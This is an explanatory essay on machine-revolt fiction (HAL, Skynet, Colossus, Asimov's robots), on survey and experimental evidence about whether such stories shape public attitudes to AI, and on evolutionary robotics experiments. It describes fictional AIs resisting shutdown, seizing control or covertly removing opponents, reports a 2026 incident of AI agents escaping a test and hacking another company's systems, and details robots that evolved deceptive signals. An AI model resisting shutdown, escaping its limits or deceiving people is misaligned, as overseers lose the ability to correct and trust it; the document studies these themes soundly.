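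In Clarke's account, HAL wants to complete the mission and does not seek freedom or power. The philosopher Dennett (2020) asks in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* whether a court could convict HAL. The law requires a guilty mind, but a purpose and some relevant beliefs are enough, even without feelings. Dennett thinks moral responsibility also requires an agent to have beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. He finds these in HAL, who remarks that he cannot rid himself of a suspicion. Dennett sees little sign of them in Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996.

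Dennett then considers how he would defend HAL. An emotional breakdown would diminish HAL's responsibility, as it does for human offenders. HAL could also plead self-defence. Dennett would call the disconnection assault rather than murder, because Bowman removes HAL's memory units without smashing them, but HAL may not have known it was reversible. HAL may also have believed that the mission would fail without him, in which case he faced the same choice as a person who values a mission above everything else.

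HAL knows the astronauts oppose him and acts against them, which meets two of the three conditions for a revolt. His aim may not meet the third, because people gave him the mission. In a passage Dennett quotes, Clarke says HAL will carry on alone by "following the orders that had been given to him" for an extreme emergency. This makes him more like the robot that resists its owner to finish fetching the coffee than like Radius.

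Kubrick told Gelmis that he wanted people to think about sharing a planet with machines at least as intelligent as themselves and capable of the same emotions. For this purpose HAL had to have something to lose, so a simple malfunction would not have been enough. In his last scene, HAL says that he is afraid while Bowman, almost silent, disconnects him.

### Self-defence: Skynet

In James Cameron's *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that the machines' war began when the computer network that ran American defences became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, including those on its own side, and decided to exterminate them. He does not mention anyone trying to switch it off.

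Cameron added self-preservation as a motive in *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991). Filmsite recounts that the United States removes human decisions from strategic defence, and Skynet becomes self-aware in August 1997. Its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet responds by launching nuclear missiles at Russia, and the Russian counterattack kills Skynet's enemies in the United States. In the screenplay, which Rhizome quotes, three billion people die.

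Skynet may simply want to survive. But an article in The Conversation suggests that it may have done exactly what its makers set it up to do, which was to defend against all attacks. If its instructions did not exempt its operators, their attempt to shut it down would count as an attack. Cameron leaves both readings open. Self-defence explains the first strike better than it explains the decades Skynet then spends hunting survivors who can no longer switch it off.

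In his two Terminator films, Cameron needs Skynet only as an enemy that nobody can bargain with, and a few lines of dialogue about the future are enough to establish that. Skynet is also the only machine in the films that turns on its makers. The Terminators, the killing machines that audiences remember, carry out its orders. In the second film, the human resistance reprograms a Terminator of the same model as the killer in the first, and it protects a boy just as faithfully.

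### Rule for our own good: *Colossus*

In Jones's *Colossus* (1966), filmed in 1970 as *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the American government gives a computer sole control of its nuclear missiles. Its designer, Charles Forbin, seals the computer off so that no enemy, traitor or frightened politician can interfere with it. Colossus detects a Soviet counterpart called Guardian and demands a connection. When the two governments cut the link, the machines launch missiles until the governments restore it. Colossus then takes charge of the world.

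Colossus wants to prevent war, as Forbin built it to do. It concludes that the most reliable way is to rule the people who start wars, and it has people killed when they plot against it. In the film it also promises to end famine and disease and predicts that people will come to love it, but Forbin replies that they never will.

Unlike HAL, Colossus does not break down, and it may well keep its promises. Jones uses the revolt to ask whether peace would be worth having under a ruler nobody can remove. He also makes the safety measures cause the disaster, because Forbin and his colleagues cannot stop Colossus after deliberately making it impossible to stop.

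### Asimov's reply to the revolt plot

Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories in 1939, was tired of reading about robots that destroyed their makers. He called the fear behind these stories the Frankenstein complex, after Mary Shelley's novel of 1818, in which a scientist abandons the living creature he has made and it takes revenge on him. Asimov thought that engineers would build safeguards into robots, much as a knife has a hilt to protect the hand. His safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which he first set out in full in the story "Runaround" (1942). In brief, they are:

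1. A robot may not injure a human being, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless this conflicts with the First or Second Law.

The order of Asimov's laws rules out Skynet's motive, because self-protection comes last. The Second Law also rules out Radius's refusal to work. But the laws allow conflicts like HAL's, and Asimov built many of his plots on such conflicts.

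In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to collect selenium from a pool. Asimov treats the laws as pressures that vary in strength. The men gave the order casually, so the Second Law pushes Speedy forward only weakly. Because he is expensive, his makers strengthened the Third Law, which pushes him away from danger, and the danger grows as he nears the pool. At a certain distance the two pressures balance, and Speedy circles the pool for hours, behaving as if he were drunk. When one of the men walks out into the deadly heat, the First Law overrides the other two and Speedy rescues him.

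"Liar!" (1941) is closer to HAL's situation. A robot that can read minds tells people whatever they want to hear, because he counts hurt feelings as harm. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin points out that the lies hurt people too. Since he can neither speak nor stay silent without doing harm, he breaks down completely.

Asimov also considered what would happen if people weakened the laws for convenience. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), robots at a research station keep dragging scientists away from slight doses of radiation, so the authorities remove the part of the First Law that forbids robots to let people come to harm. Calvin sees that a robot could now drop a heavy weight above someone, knowing it was fast enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it. A colleague accuses her of having a Frankenstein complex, but one of the altered robots later tries to attack her.

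Even when the laws work as intended, they can lead to rule by machines. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), computers called the Machines manage the world economy. Small errors in their instructions cause some people to lose their positions, all of them members of a movement that opposes the Machines. Calvin works out that the errors are deliberate. The Machines now apply the First Law to humanity as a whole, and since humanity would suffer without them, they protect themselves by quietly removing their opponents from influence. Their rule resembles that of Colossus, but they don't rely on missiles. A politician in the story calls this horrible, while Calvin thinks it may be wonderful. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov made the duty to humanity a separate law that ranks above the other three.

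Some readers have treated Asimov's laws of robotics as a proposal for engineers. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, the researcher Kanta Dihal says that a hundred-page US Navy report referred to them, which she finds "slightly terrifying" because the laws are a storytelling device. Her view is consistent with Asimov's plots, many of which depend on the laws going wrong.

### Slaves, workers and the hopes behind the fear

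Readers often take robot revolts as stories about slavery or class, and Čapek gives them plenty of evidence. Owners buy and sell his robots, and Helena's league resembles the societies that campaigned to abolish slavery. The leaflet addressed to "Robots throughout the world" echoes the call to the workers of the world in *The Communist Manifesto*. Of the humans on the island, the robots spare only Alquist, because he "works with his hands like the Robots". Domin plans to prevent another rising by building robots of different colours and languages in every country so that they will hate one another, a familiar way to keep subject peoples and workforces divided.

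But the robots also take workers' jobs and fire on crowds, so they can't simply stand for the working class. Čapek makes them both the resentful worker and the machine that replaces him. This gives the play much of its force, and it also means that no single political reading fits every scene.

Asimov's Second Law makes a robot obey any human, however cruel or stupid. In "The Bicentennial Man" (1976), two men decide to take the robot Andrew apart for fun, and he cannot stop them if they order him firmly enough not to resist. Andrew responds by campaigning for legal rights. He never revolts, but he has much the same complaint as the robots in *R.U.R.* Reading machine revolt as a slave revolt explains less about Skynet, which its makers treat as a weapon and which never complains about its work.

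A broader reading begins with what people hope to gain from machines. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and fears for intelligent machines in fiction and reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and sorted their main themes into four pairs, each with a hope and a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
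| Gratification: AI that fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people becoming redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI that turns against us |

In each pair, control links the hope to the fear. People hope for power from a machine they control, and they fear an uprising if they lose control of it. *Colossus* and the *Terminator* films fit this pattern, since both begin with a government that wants an unbeatable weapon. *R.U.R.* combines two of the pairs. Domin promises a life without work, and people become so unnecessary that they stop having children. Armies also buy robots to defeat their enemies and eventually lose to the robots. HAL fits less neatly, because nobody on *Discovery* is trying to gain power over anyone, although his makers do want to control a secret.

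The scheme groups stories by what people wanted from the machine, so revolts with quite different motives can fall into the same category. It also can't show how common uprisings are, because a theme may recur in many works and still appear in only a small share of all stories.

### Is revolt a Western preoccupation?

Commentators often contrast a Western fear of robots with a Japanese fondness for them. They usually cite *R.U.R.* or *The Terminator* for the West and, for Japan, Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, a comic begun in 1952 whose robot hero protects people.

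The contrast is weaker in older stories. A Royal Society report on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018 traces imagined intelligent machines back to Homer's *Iliad*, where the smith-god Hephaestus has golden maidservants who help him walk and show no sign of rebelling. Hephaestus is also supposed to have made Talos, a bronze giant who throws boulders at invaders in the *Argonautica*, an epic of the third century BC. *The automaton chronicles* (Cave and Dihal, 2018) mentions Talos as the supposed first "killer robot", but he attacks strangers as part of his job guarding Crete.

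Japanese writers have also told stories of revolt. In Tezuka's *Metropolis* (1949), published three years before *Astro Boy*, an artificial being called Michi learns that it is not human and leads the city's robots against the people. Centuries earlier, the tale *Tsukumogami-ki* described old household tools that come to life and take revenge after their owners throw them out.

In the *Popol Vuh*, which K'iche' Maya authors wrote down in the sixteenth century, the gods make wooden people who turn out to be heartless and forgetful. When the gods destroy them, their household objects join the attack. The grinding stones complain of having maize ground on their faces every day, and the pots complain of being burned on the fire. These objects are tools rather than machines, but they have the same grievance as Čapek's robots.

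These examples show that Western writers did not invent stories about artificial beings revolting and are not the only ones to tell them. Revolt could still be more common in Western fiction, but the famous cases are not enough to tell, because they come from a narrow group of storytellers. Beth Singler, another researcher quoted in the University of Cambridge's article, says that most stories about AI are "written for and by young, white men". A fair comparison would need ordinary stories from several languages, including the many in which the robot does its work without revolting.

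## Do stories of machine revolt change what the public expects of AI?

Stories of machine revolt give people vivid pictures of how AI could go wrong, but researchers have found little evidence that the stories make the public as a whole more afraid of it. In surveys, people who watch a lot of science fiction are often more favourable to AI and robots than people who don't, although the keenest fans are more opposed to autonomous weapons.

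Arguments about the influence of these stories often mix up three claims:

- people know the stories;
- people who watch them think differently about AI from people who don't;
- watching them causes the difference.

A survey that asks what comes to mind when people hear about AI can show whether they associate it with stories of machine revolt. Finding out whether people who watch these stories have different expectations of AI requires comparing viewers with non-viewers. The best evidence that the stories change expectations is an experiment that randomly assigns who sees them, because without random assignment the two groups may have differed from the start.

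### How well people know the stories

*Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports on an online survey from March 2020 that asked a representative sample of 1,936 American adults what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 11 per cent mentioned science fiction without prompting. *The Terminator* or Skynet came up most often, with 35 mentions, while HAL or *2001* had 10. Nearly half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computer". Only 56 people, about 3 per cent, mentioned AI taking over or the end of the world.

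These figures probably understate how many people know the stories, because many respondents typed a single word. People mention the stories more in longer conversations. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students on non-technical courses in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25. Fifty referred to science fiction without being prompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it."

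Vicsek and Pinter asked the students to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and asked separately what they expected to happen. The students easily imagined bad futures, including wars against robots and machine dictatorships. One student answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly vague or modest, such as better healthcare or robots that wash the dishes.

Students who pictured a machine uprising did not necessarily expect one. Most thought the films contained some truth but exaggerated it, and they tended to place the worst outcomes 100 to 200 years away. The second group of students, many of whom had used ChatGPT or similar tools, relied less on films and more on their own experience.

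Sixty students in one city can't represent the public, but they show that people can learn the plot of *The Terminator* from jokes and conversation without seeing it. A comparison between viewers and non-viewers could therefore miss an influence that has reached both groups.

### Are science fiction viewers more afraid of AI?

The 2020 survey also asked people how often they watched science fiction. According to the University of Delaware, where Brewer works, 67 per cent of frequent viewers favoured doing more to develop AI, compared with 55 per cent of people who didn't watch the genre. Frequent viewers were also more likely to believe that AI would do more good than harm.

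Riek, Adams and Robinson (2011), in *Exposure to Cinematic Depictions of Robots and Attitudes Towards Them*, found a similar pattern for robots. In 2010 they asked 287 people which of 12 robot films they had seen. Roughly half the films had friendly robots and half had threatening ones. Participants also answered 11 questions measuring negative attitudes towards robots.

People who had seen more of the films had less negative attitudes. The correlation was −0.28, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect negative one, so the number of films seen accounted for about 8 per cent of the variation in attitudes. Of the individual films, only *Bicentennial Man*, *Moon* and *WALL-E* were associated with more positive attitudes, and all three have sympathetic robots. People who had seen *The Terminator* or *2001* did not differ detectably in attitude from people who hadn't.

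Neither survey shows that films make people like robots or AI. People choose what to watch, and someone already keen on technology is more likely both to watch films about robots and to welcome real ones. Riek and colleagues acknowledge this problem, called self-selection. Their sample may have made it worse, since 132 participants were at a London film event and about to enter a room where a robot was on show.

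One partial remedy is to compare viewers with non-viewers who are alike in other ways. Brewer and colleagues did this statistically, adjusting for education, income, gender, politics, reliance on technology, respect for scientific authority, and how often people followed technology news or talked about technology. After these adjustments, the most frequent science fiction viewers scored only about 0.12 points higher than the least frequent on a 0-to-4 scale of support for AI. This difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

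Much of the difference between 67 and 55 per cent therefore probably reflects the kind of people who watch science fiction. But if watching science fiction leads people to follow technology news, adjusting for news use also removes part of a real effect.

Brewer and colleagues re-interviewed 1,205 of the same people about six months later. This gives better evidence about causes because the researchers could account for each person's initial views. Science fiction viewing in March did not predict a change in support for AI by the autumn, but following technology news did. People who followed it almost every day moved about 0.3 points further towards supporting AI than people who rarely followed it.

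Of 114 stories about AI from major American newspapers and broadcasters at the time, 55 per cent presented it as a source of progress and 33 per cent as dangerous or out of control. Brewer and colleagues think the favourable coverage helped to win people over. Yet when people gave their first thoughts about AI, more mentioned dangers (13 per cent) than progress (9 per cent).

Science fiction may still matter in combination with other influences. Among people who regularly followed technology news, predicted support in the autumn was 2.89 for science fiction fans and 2.30 for non-viewers. Among the fans, it was 1.77 for those who regularly talked about technology and 2.65 for those who never did. Brewer and colleagues suggest that frightening films may give people more to talk about than reassuring ones. Together, these combinations explained less than an additional 1 per cent of the variation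 in support, so they are better treated as leads for further research than as established effects.

### Does watching cause the difference?

People can't reliably report whether films have influenced them, because they can't compare their present opinion with the one they would hold if they had never come across science fiction. Eight of Vicsek and Pinter's students said it had not influenced them, yet seven of the eight brought it up unprompted in their interviews. The other 52 may be overestimating its influence, because a film can give people a handy example without changing their minds. A few students said they had become more positive about AI because they found the films too negative.

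The experts whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* complained that popular stories distract the public from what AI can currently do. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Reynolds (2023) argues that the *Terminator* films have helped shape public perceptions for almost 40 years. Experts' impressions like these are no substitute for testing whether the stories change what people expect of AI.

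Most of Reynolds's evidence concerns American defence officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, discussed what he called the "Terminator conundrum" of lethal machines whose reasoning people can't follow. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators". Reynolds worries that such talk makes faster weapons development seem necessary for safety. These examples show officials using the Terminator films to explain their concerns, which they might have had anyway.

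Campaigners who want to ban autonomous weapons, which can attack without a human decision, call these weapons "killer robots". Opponents accuse the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public. In an experiment described on the website Good Authority, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to test whether the phrase changed people's attitudes. It made no significant difference.

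Half of the sample was asked which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then about the weapons. The other half was asked about the weapons first. If thinking about these films made people more fearful, the first half should have been more opposed to the weapons. Overall, the order of the questions made no significant difference.

People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and the keenest fans were even more opposed if the film questions came first. Since Young and Carpenter varied the order of the questions, the reminder probably strengthened the fans' opposition. But the questions could only remind fans of stories they already knew, so the result doesn't show that watching those stories had turned them against the weapons. Young and Carpenter describe the effect among fans as strong in their summary but give no figure for it. The result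 is compatible with the Delaware survey, because a person can welcome AI in general and still object to weapons that decide whom to kill.

In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two whole films of similar length. One was *Robot & Frank*, about an ageing jewel thief and his service robot, and the other was *Safety Not Guaranteed*, about journalists who interview the inventor of a time machine. Students who saw the robot film had a clearer idea of what service robots could do for elderly people, by one point on a five-point scale. The difference was almost as large two weeks later.

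The film did not make students significantly more willing to use such a robot. The estimated difference was 0.16 points on a five-point scale, but with so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

Appel and colleagues did find an indirect connection. The film gave students a clearer idea of the robots. Students with a clearer idea felt that robots fitted better with their own principles, and those who felt this were more willing to use one. But the researchers randomised only which film each student watched. The later steps are correlations, and a student who already liked robots might have scored highly on all three measures.

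Mara and Appel's *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015) reports a related experiment in which 75 people met a humanlike robot called Telenoid. Those who had first read a science fiction story found it less eerie than those who had read an information leaflet or nothing.

Neither of these experiments tested a story of revolt. Appel and colleagues accept that a film that presents technology as a dangerous result of human pride might have had a more negative effect. The findings show that fiction can change how people understand and react to robots, but they don't show how *The Terminator* affects its audience.

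Brewer and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Bingaman and colleagues showed participants pictures of either threatening machines, such as Skynet, or friendly helper robots. Participants also read about either the benefits or the dangers of AI. Support for AI was lowest among people who saw the threatening pictures and read about the dangers, and highest among those who saw the friendly pictures and read about the benefits. A frightening character may therefore have more effect when it accompanies a warning about AI's dangers.

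### Do warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms?

Some critics worry that stories of AI escaping human control, whether from films or from scientists, draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, most of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. One group read five news headlines and short introductions about AI as a catastrophic risk. Other groups read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines.

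The headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one. The increase was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Concern about present harms did not fall consistently. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was close to statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the larger third experiment, where participants also rated AI as more likely to cause present harms than catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

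This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals forget about present harms. It can't show what decades of films do, or how governments and funders divide their attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, also makes the point about governments and funders, and treats the effect on political agendas and funding as an open question.

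A sustained argument may change opinions more than headlines do. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 attendees before and after the event. Their average estimate of the probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to human extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Among the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 points.

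The attendees had chosen to come, and their estimates were already far above those of AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5 per cent. The study had no control group. It measured opinions just after the event, so the change may not have lasted, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

### Polls before and after the summer of 2026

Polls show how worried people are about losing control of AI, but not whether films are the reason. In August 2025 Reuters and Ipsos surveyed more than 4,400 American adults. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67 per cent thought AI would have consequences beyond our control, and 47 per cent called it bad for humanity. More people worried about permanent job losses (71 per cent) and political chaos (77 per cent).

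In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a test and hacked into another company's systems. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, found that 39 per cent thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11 per cent a positive one. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that the negative figure was up from 36 per cent in August and was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos first asked the question in March.

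This is weak evidence that the incident changed opinion. Chance alone could produce a three-point difference between two samples of about this size. August was also part of the summer in which OpenAI made its disclosures, so the August poll isn't a clear baseline. Nor is the 47 per cent from 2025, because it comes from a different question. Comparing it directly with the 39 per cent would wrongly suggest that people had become less worried.

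Other news could also have affected the September result. AI companies were calling for a slowdown, and 69 per cent of respondents said they had followed that story. An Anthropic researcher had resigned publicly over concerns that AI could wipe out humanity. If worry did increase during these weeks, recent events are a more likely cause than films that people had known for decades, although the films may have affected how people understood them.

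Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about AI's potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most of the 2,051 US adults surveyed in mid-September worried that AI would act on its own to harm people.

In both polls, however, people were more worried about humans using AI to harm others than about machines revolting. Films such as *The Terminator* may have shaped public fears, but they have not made revolt the main one.

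Political differences are also hard to explain by films alone. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports another September poll, in which 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. In Brewer and colleagues' 2020 survey, however, Republicans were less inclined to support AI. The questions differed, but the parties seem to have switched positions in six years while the best-known films stayed the same.

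The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press-NORC poll. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers. Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, said people relate to *Terminator*, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

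### The language of revolt and evolution

Some news reports in 2026 used words that would suit a story of machine revolt. The Straits Times article says that OpenAI's agents "escaped a controlled test". The Los Angeles Times article describes the risk that AI could "evade human control and hurt humanity" as "once the stuff of science fiction". *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports on a Politico poll about whether AI could "outright destroy humanity".

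"Escaped" can mean that a program went beyond the limits of its test, but it also suggests a prisoner who wanted to get out, so readers may assume a motive that nobody has yet established. Going beyond the limits of a test is not by itself a revolt as defined earlier.

The coverage did not consistently cast machines as rebels. In its headline, The Straits Times blames AI companies for not doing enough to prevent disaster. CBS News emphasises that Americans want to slow AI down without stopping it, a calmer picture than Landymore's headline from the same week. A few articles can't show how common the language of revolt was. Brewer and colleagues' count of news stories dates from 2020, when a *New York Times* article already raised the prospect of "malevolent artificial intelligence gone amok". A similar count for 2026 would show whether such wording had become more common.

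The experiments suggest that a dramatic label matters less than what a report claims. Young and Carpenter varied the name given to a weapon and found no significant effect. Hoes and Gilardi showed people headlines and introductions about catastrophic risks, and the readers came to see AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. The two experiments had different subjects and methods, so the comparison is only suggestive.

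Describing AI in evolutionary terms, as a "new species" or humanity's "successor", might itself make its rise seem natural and impossible to stop, which could alarm people or make them give up on controlling it. None of the experiments described here tested such wording. Researchers could do so by giving two randomly chosen groups the same account of AI, calling it a new species in one version and a new technology in the other.

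Theusch, the truck driver, said AI is "going to evolve" and that he could do nothing to control it. By "evolve" he may only have meant that AI will keep changing, and he could have felt just as powerless if he had used a different word.

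## What happened when robots and programs were made to evolve?

When researchers made programs and robots evolve, they often got exploitation and concealment they had not asked for. Some programs evolved to copy themselves using other programs' code, and robots competing for food evolved to reveal less about where it was. Neither result requires intent, because a variant that happens to behave this way leaves more copies than its rivals. People built the environments and could stop the experiments at any time. Software copied the robots' specifications, so the robots did not reproduce by themselves, and in most of the experiments their bodies existed only in simulation.

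### One generation, step by step

Evolutionary robotics means designing robot controllers or bodies by repeated variation and selection. For example, *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, 2007) describes small tracked robots bred at EPFL, a Swiss technical university in Lausanne. The robots searched for "food" in an arena three metres square. The food was a red light above a disc of grey paper, and the "poison" was another red light above black paper, so a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the paper. Each robot had a camera with an all-round view and a ring that could shine blue.

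One generation went like this:

1. **Genome.** Each robot has a string of 240 bits, which are random at the start. Every eight bits make up one gene, and each gene stands for a number between −1 and 1.
2. **Controller.** The 30 genes set the strengths of 30 connections in a small neural network. Ten inputs register food, poison, and the amount of red and blue light in each of four directions. Three outputs drive the left track, the right track and the blue light.
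3. **Trial.** Ten robots share the arena for one minute, sensing and acting 20 times a second. Each group goes through ten trials.
4. **Score.** A robot gains a point for every twentieth of a second on the food paper and loses a point for every twentieth of a second on the poison paper.
5. **Selection.** The computer ranks all 1,000 robots and keeps the genomes of the best 200.
6. **Mutation.** The computer pairs these genomes, occasionally swaps sections between them, and gives each bit a 1 per cent chance of mutating. A new genome therefore has 2.4 mutations on average. The new genomes go into the next 1,000 robots, and the cycle begins again.

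The controller multiplies each input by the strength of its connection and adds up the results. The blue light comes on if its total is above zero. Suppose the connection from the food sensor to the light has a strength of 0.8, and everything else the robot senses contributes −0.3. The total is 0.5, so the robot lights up at the food. If a mutation changes 0.8 to −0.2 in the robot's offspring, the total becomes −0.5 and the offspring stays dark at the food. Nothing in the controller represents what other robots know or want.

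This is artificial selection, because the researchers decided what earned points, though not how the robots should earn them. The cycle ran for 500 generations in a simulation that modelled the physics of real robots. When Floreano and colleagues then loaded the evolved genomes into real robots, the robots behaved as they had in the simulation.

### Steering, recharging and ambush

In experiments with simpler tasks, robots evolved behaviours that the score did not specify. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes round, two-wheeled robots that evolved to drive through a looping maze without hitting the walls. Most managed it in fewer than 100 generations. The robots could travel in either direction, but the best ones all led with the side that had more sensors. They also kept to about half their top speed, because their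 sensors updated only about three times a second and faster robots hit walls before detecting them.

In another experiment, robots had a simulated battery that ran down in 50 steps and refilled when they crossed a black patch on the floor. After 200 generations, the best robots explored widely and returned to the patch with about a tenth of their charge left. The score rewarded fast movement away from walls, and a robot with a flat battery could no longer move, so returning in time to recharge need not mean that a robot wanted to survive.

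Floreano and Keller also describe a contest between two evolving populations, each of 80 robots. Predators scored by touching prey quickly, and prey scored by avoiding them. The predators could see further, but the prey could drive twice as fast. In one simulated run, predators became so good at catching prey that they usually made a catch before reaching a wall, so they lost the ability to avoid walls. Later, when the prey were racing along the walls, predators evolved to back up against a wall and wait. The prey's infrared sensors detected them too late because the predators' bodies reflected less than the white wall behind them.

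None of the strategies lasted, because each one changed what worked for the other side. Some came back in altered forms. Competition between evolving machines can therefore keep changing them without making them better overall.

### How robots came to reveal less about food

In the Lausanne arena, only eight of the ten robots could feed at once, and they sometimes pushed one another off the food. A robot that lit up while feeding helped others find the food and so risked losing its own place. Floreano and colleagues varied whether each colony's ten robots were identical or unrelated, and whether selection picked the best individuals or robots from the best colonies. They ran each of the four combinations 20 times and compared the results with those from colonies whose blue lights they had disabled.

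Useful signalling evolved in three of the four combinations. Among identical robots selected as colonies, the robots in 12 of the 20 runs lit up near the food and approached blue light. In the other eight runs, they lit up near the poison and mostly avoided blue light. Signalling at the food produced a higher average score, 260 against 197. Yet no population switched to it in the last 200 generations, because a change to either the signal or the response would have ruined a system that already worked.

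Unrelated robots selected for their individual scores evolved what Floreano and colleagues call deceptive signalling. They tended to shine their lights far from the food, and their colonies scored lower than colonies with no working lights. In 17 of the 20 runs, robots still tended to approach blue light, probably because early robots flashed at random and gathered at the food, so more blue light came from there and robots that followed it did well. Once most robots followed blue light, a robot that shone its light elsewhere could draw rivals away from the food.

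The same simple controllers therefore evolved to help or to mislead, depending on which robots shared genes and whose scores determined selection. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* (2025) makes the general point that a swarm performs its user's task better when each robot's interests align more closely with the group's.

*The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) then examined the competitive case more closely. It again used 1,000 simulated robots in groups of ten, with slightly larger genomes of 264 bits, and ran 20 populations for 500 generations. In one experiment the robots had to flash at random, so they could not control what information they gave away, while in the other, light emission could evolve.

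To measure how much the blue light revealed, Mitri and colleagues divided each robot's view into quarters and ranked them from most to least blue. They then recorded how often the food lay in the bluest quarter, the next bluest and so on. If these four shares are p₁ to p₄, the uncertainty about the food's direction is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃ + p₄ ln p₄)

and the information in the light is

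I = (H_max − H) / H_max

H_max, the uncertainty when all four shares are 25 per cent, is about 1.39. The index I is 0 if the light reveals nothing about the food's direction and 1 if it reveals the direction perfectly.

When light emission could evolve, the index rose to about 0.12 by generation 16. It would have that value if, for example, the food lay in the bluest quarter 52 per cent of the time and in each of the other three 16 per cent of the time. By then robots were crowding around the food, and those that emitted less light there did better. The index then fell sharply until about generation 46. From generation 53 onwards, robots were much less likely to light up near food than near poison.

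The robots never hid the food completely. In the last ten generations, 61.5 per cent of them never lit up beside it, but 11.2 per cent lit up there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to weakening selection. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up at the food lost less by doing so. Eventually selection against lighting up there was too weak to remove new mutations that switched the lights back on.

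Mitri and colleagues tested this explanation by cutting the rates of mutation and gene swapping a hundredfold after generation 250. Signalling near the food fell by a third, as they expected, but the information in the light did not fall detectably. With fewer harmful mutations, more robots found the food and stayed there, and the larger crowd made up for the drop in signalling.

### What the "lying robots" headlines claimed

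Journalists turned both studies into stories about dishonesty. Gizmodo's *Scientists Invent Robots That Lie, Real Bender Closer Than Ever* announced that "the Age of The Machines is nigh" and described "lying cheats" that sent other robots to their "battery-death". MIT Technology Review's *Robots Evolve to Deceive* (2007) ended by speculating that robots might one day push humans aside, perhaps by deceiving them with blinking blue lights. Popular Science (2009) reported that robots had "learned to lie to each other in an attempt to hoard the resource".

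Robots in the 2007 experiments only gained and lost points. The poison did not drain their batteries, and none died. Gizmodo's description of robots as cheats had some basis, since unrelated robots did evolve misleading signals. But the paper's main result was that these robots lit up far from the food, not that they called others to the poison and drove off to feed. That may also have happened. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes to which Mitri contributed, mentions robots that evolved to signal at the poison when their competitors had come to treat blue as a sign of food. It also mentions robots that lit up after finding food but drove behind it, where others could not see the light. Its only source for the second behaviour is a personal communication.

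Popular Science made a more important mistake about the 2009 study. It said that researchers had programmed the first robots to light up at the food, which makes it look like a betrayal when later robots kept their lights off. The first robots had random genes and flashed at random. The magazine's figure of 60 per cent for robots that kept their lights off was about right, but it also said that a third of the robots had evolved to look for the liars. Mitri and colleagues found only that about a third moved away from blue light, and they found no sign that any robot could tell an honest signaller from a dishonest one.

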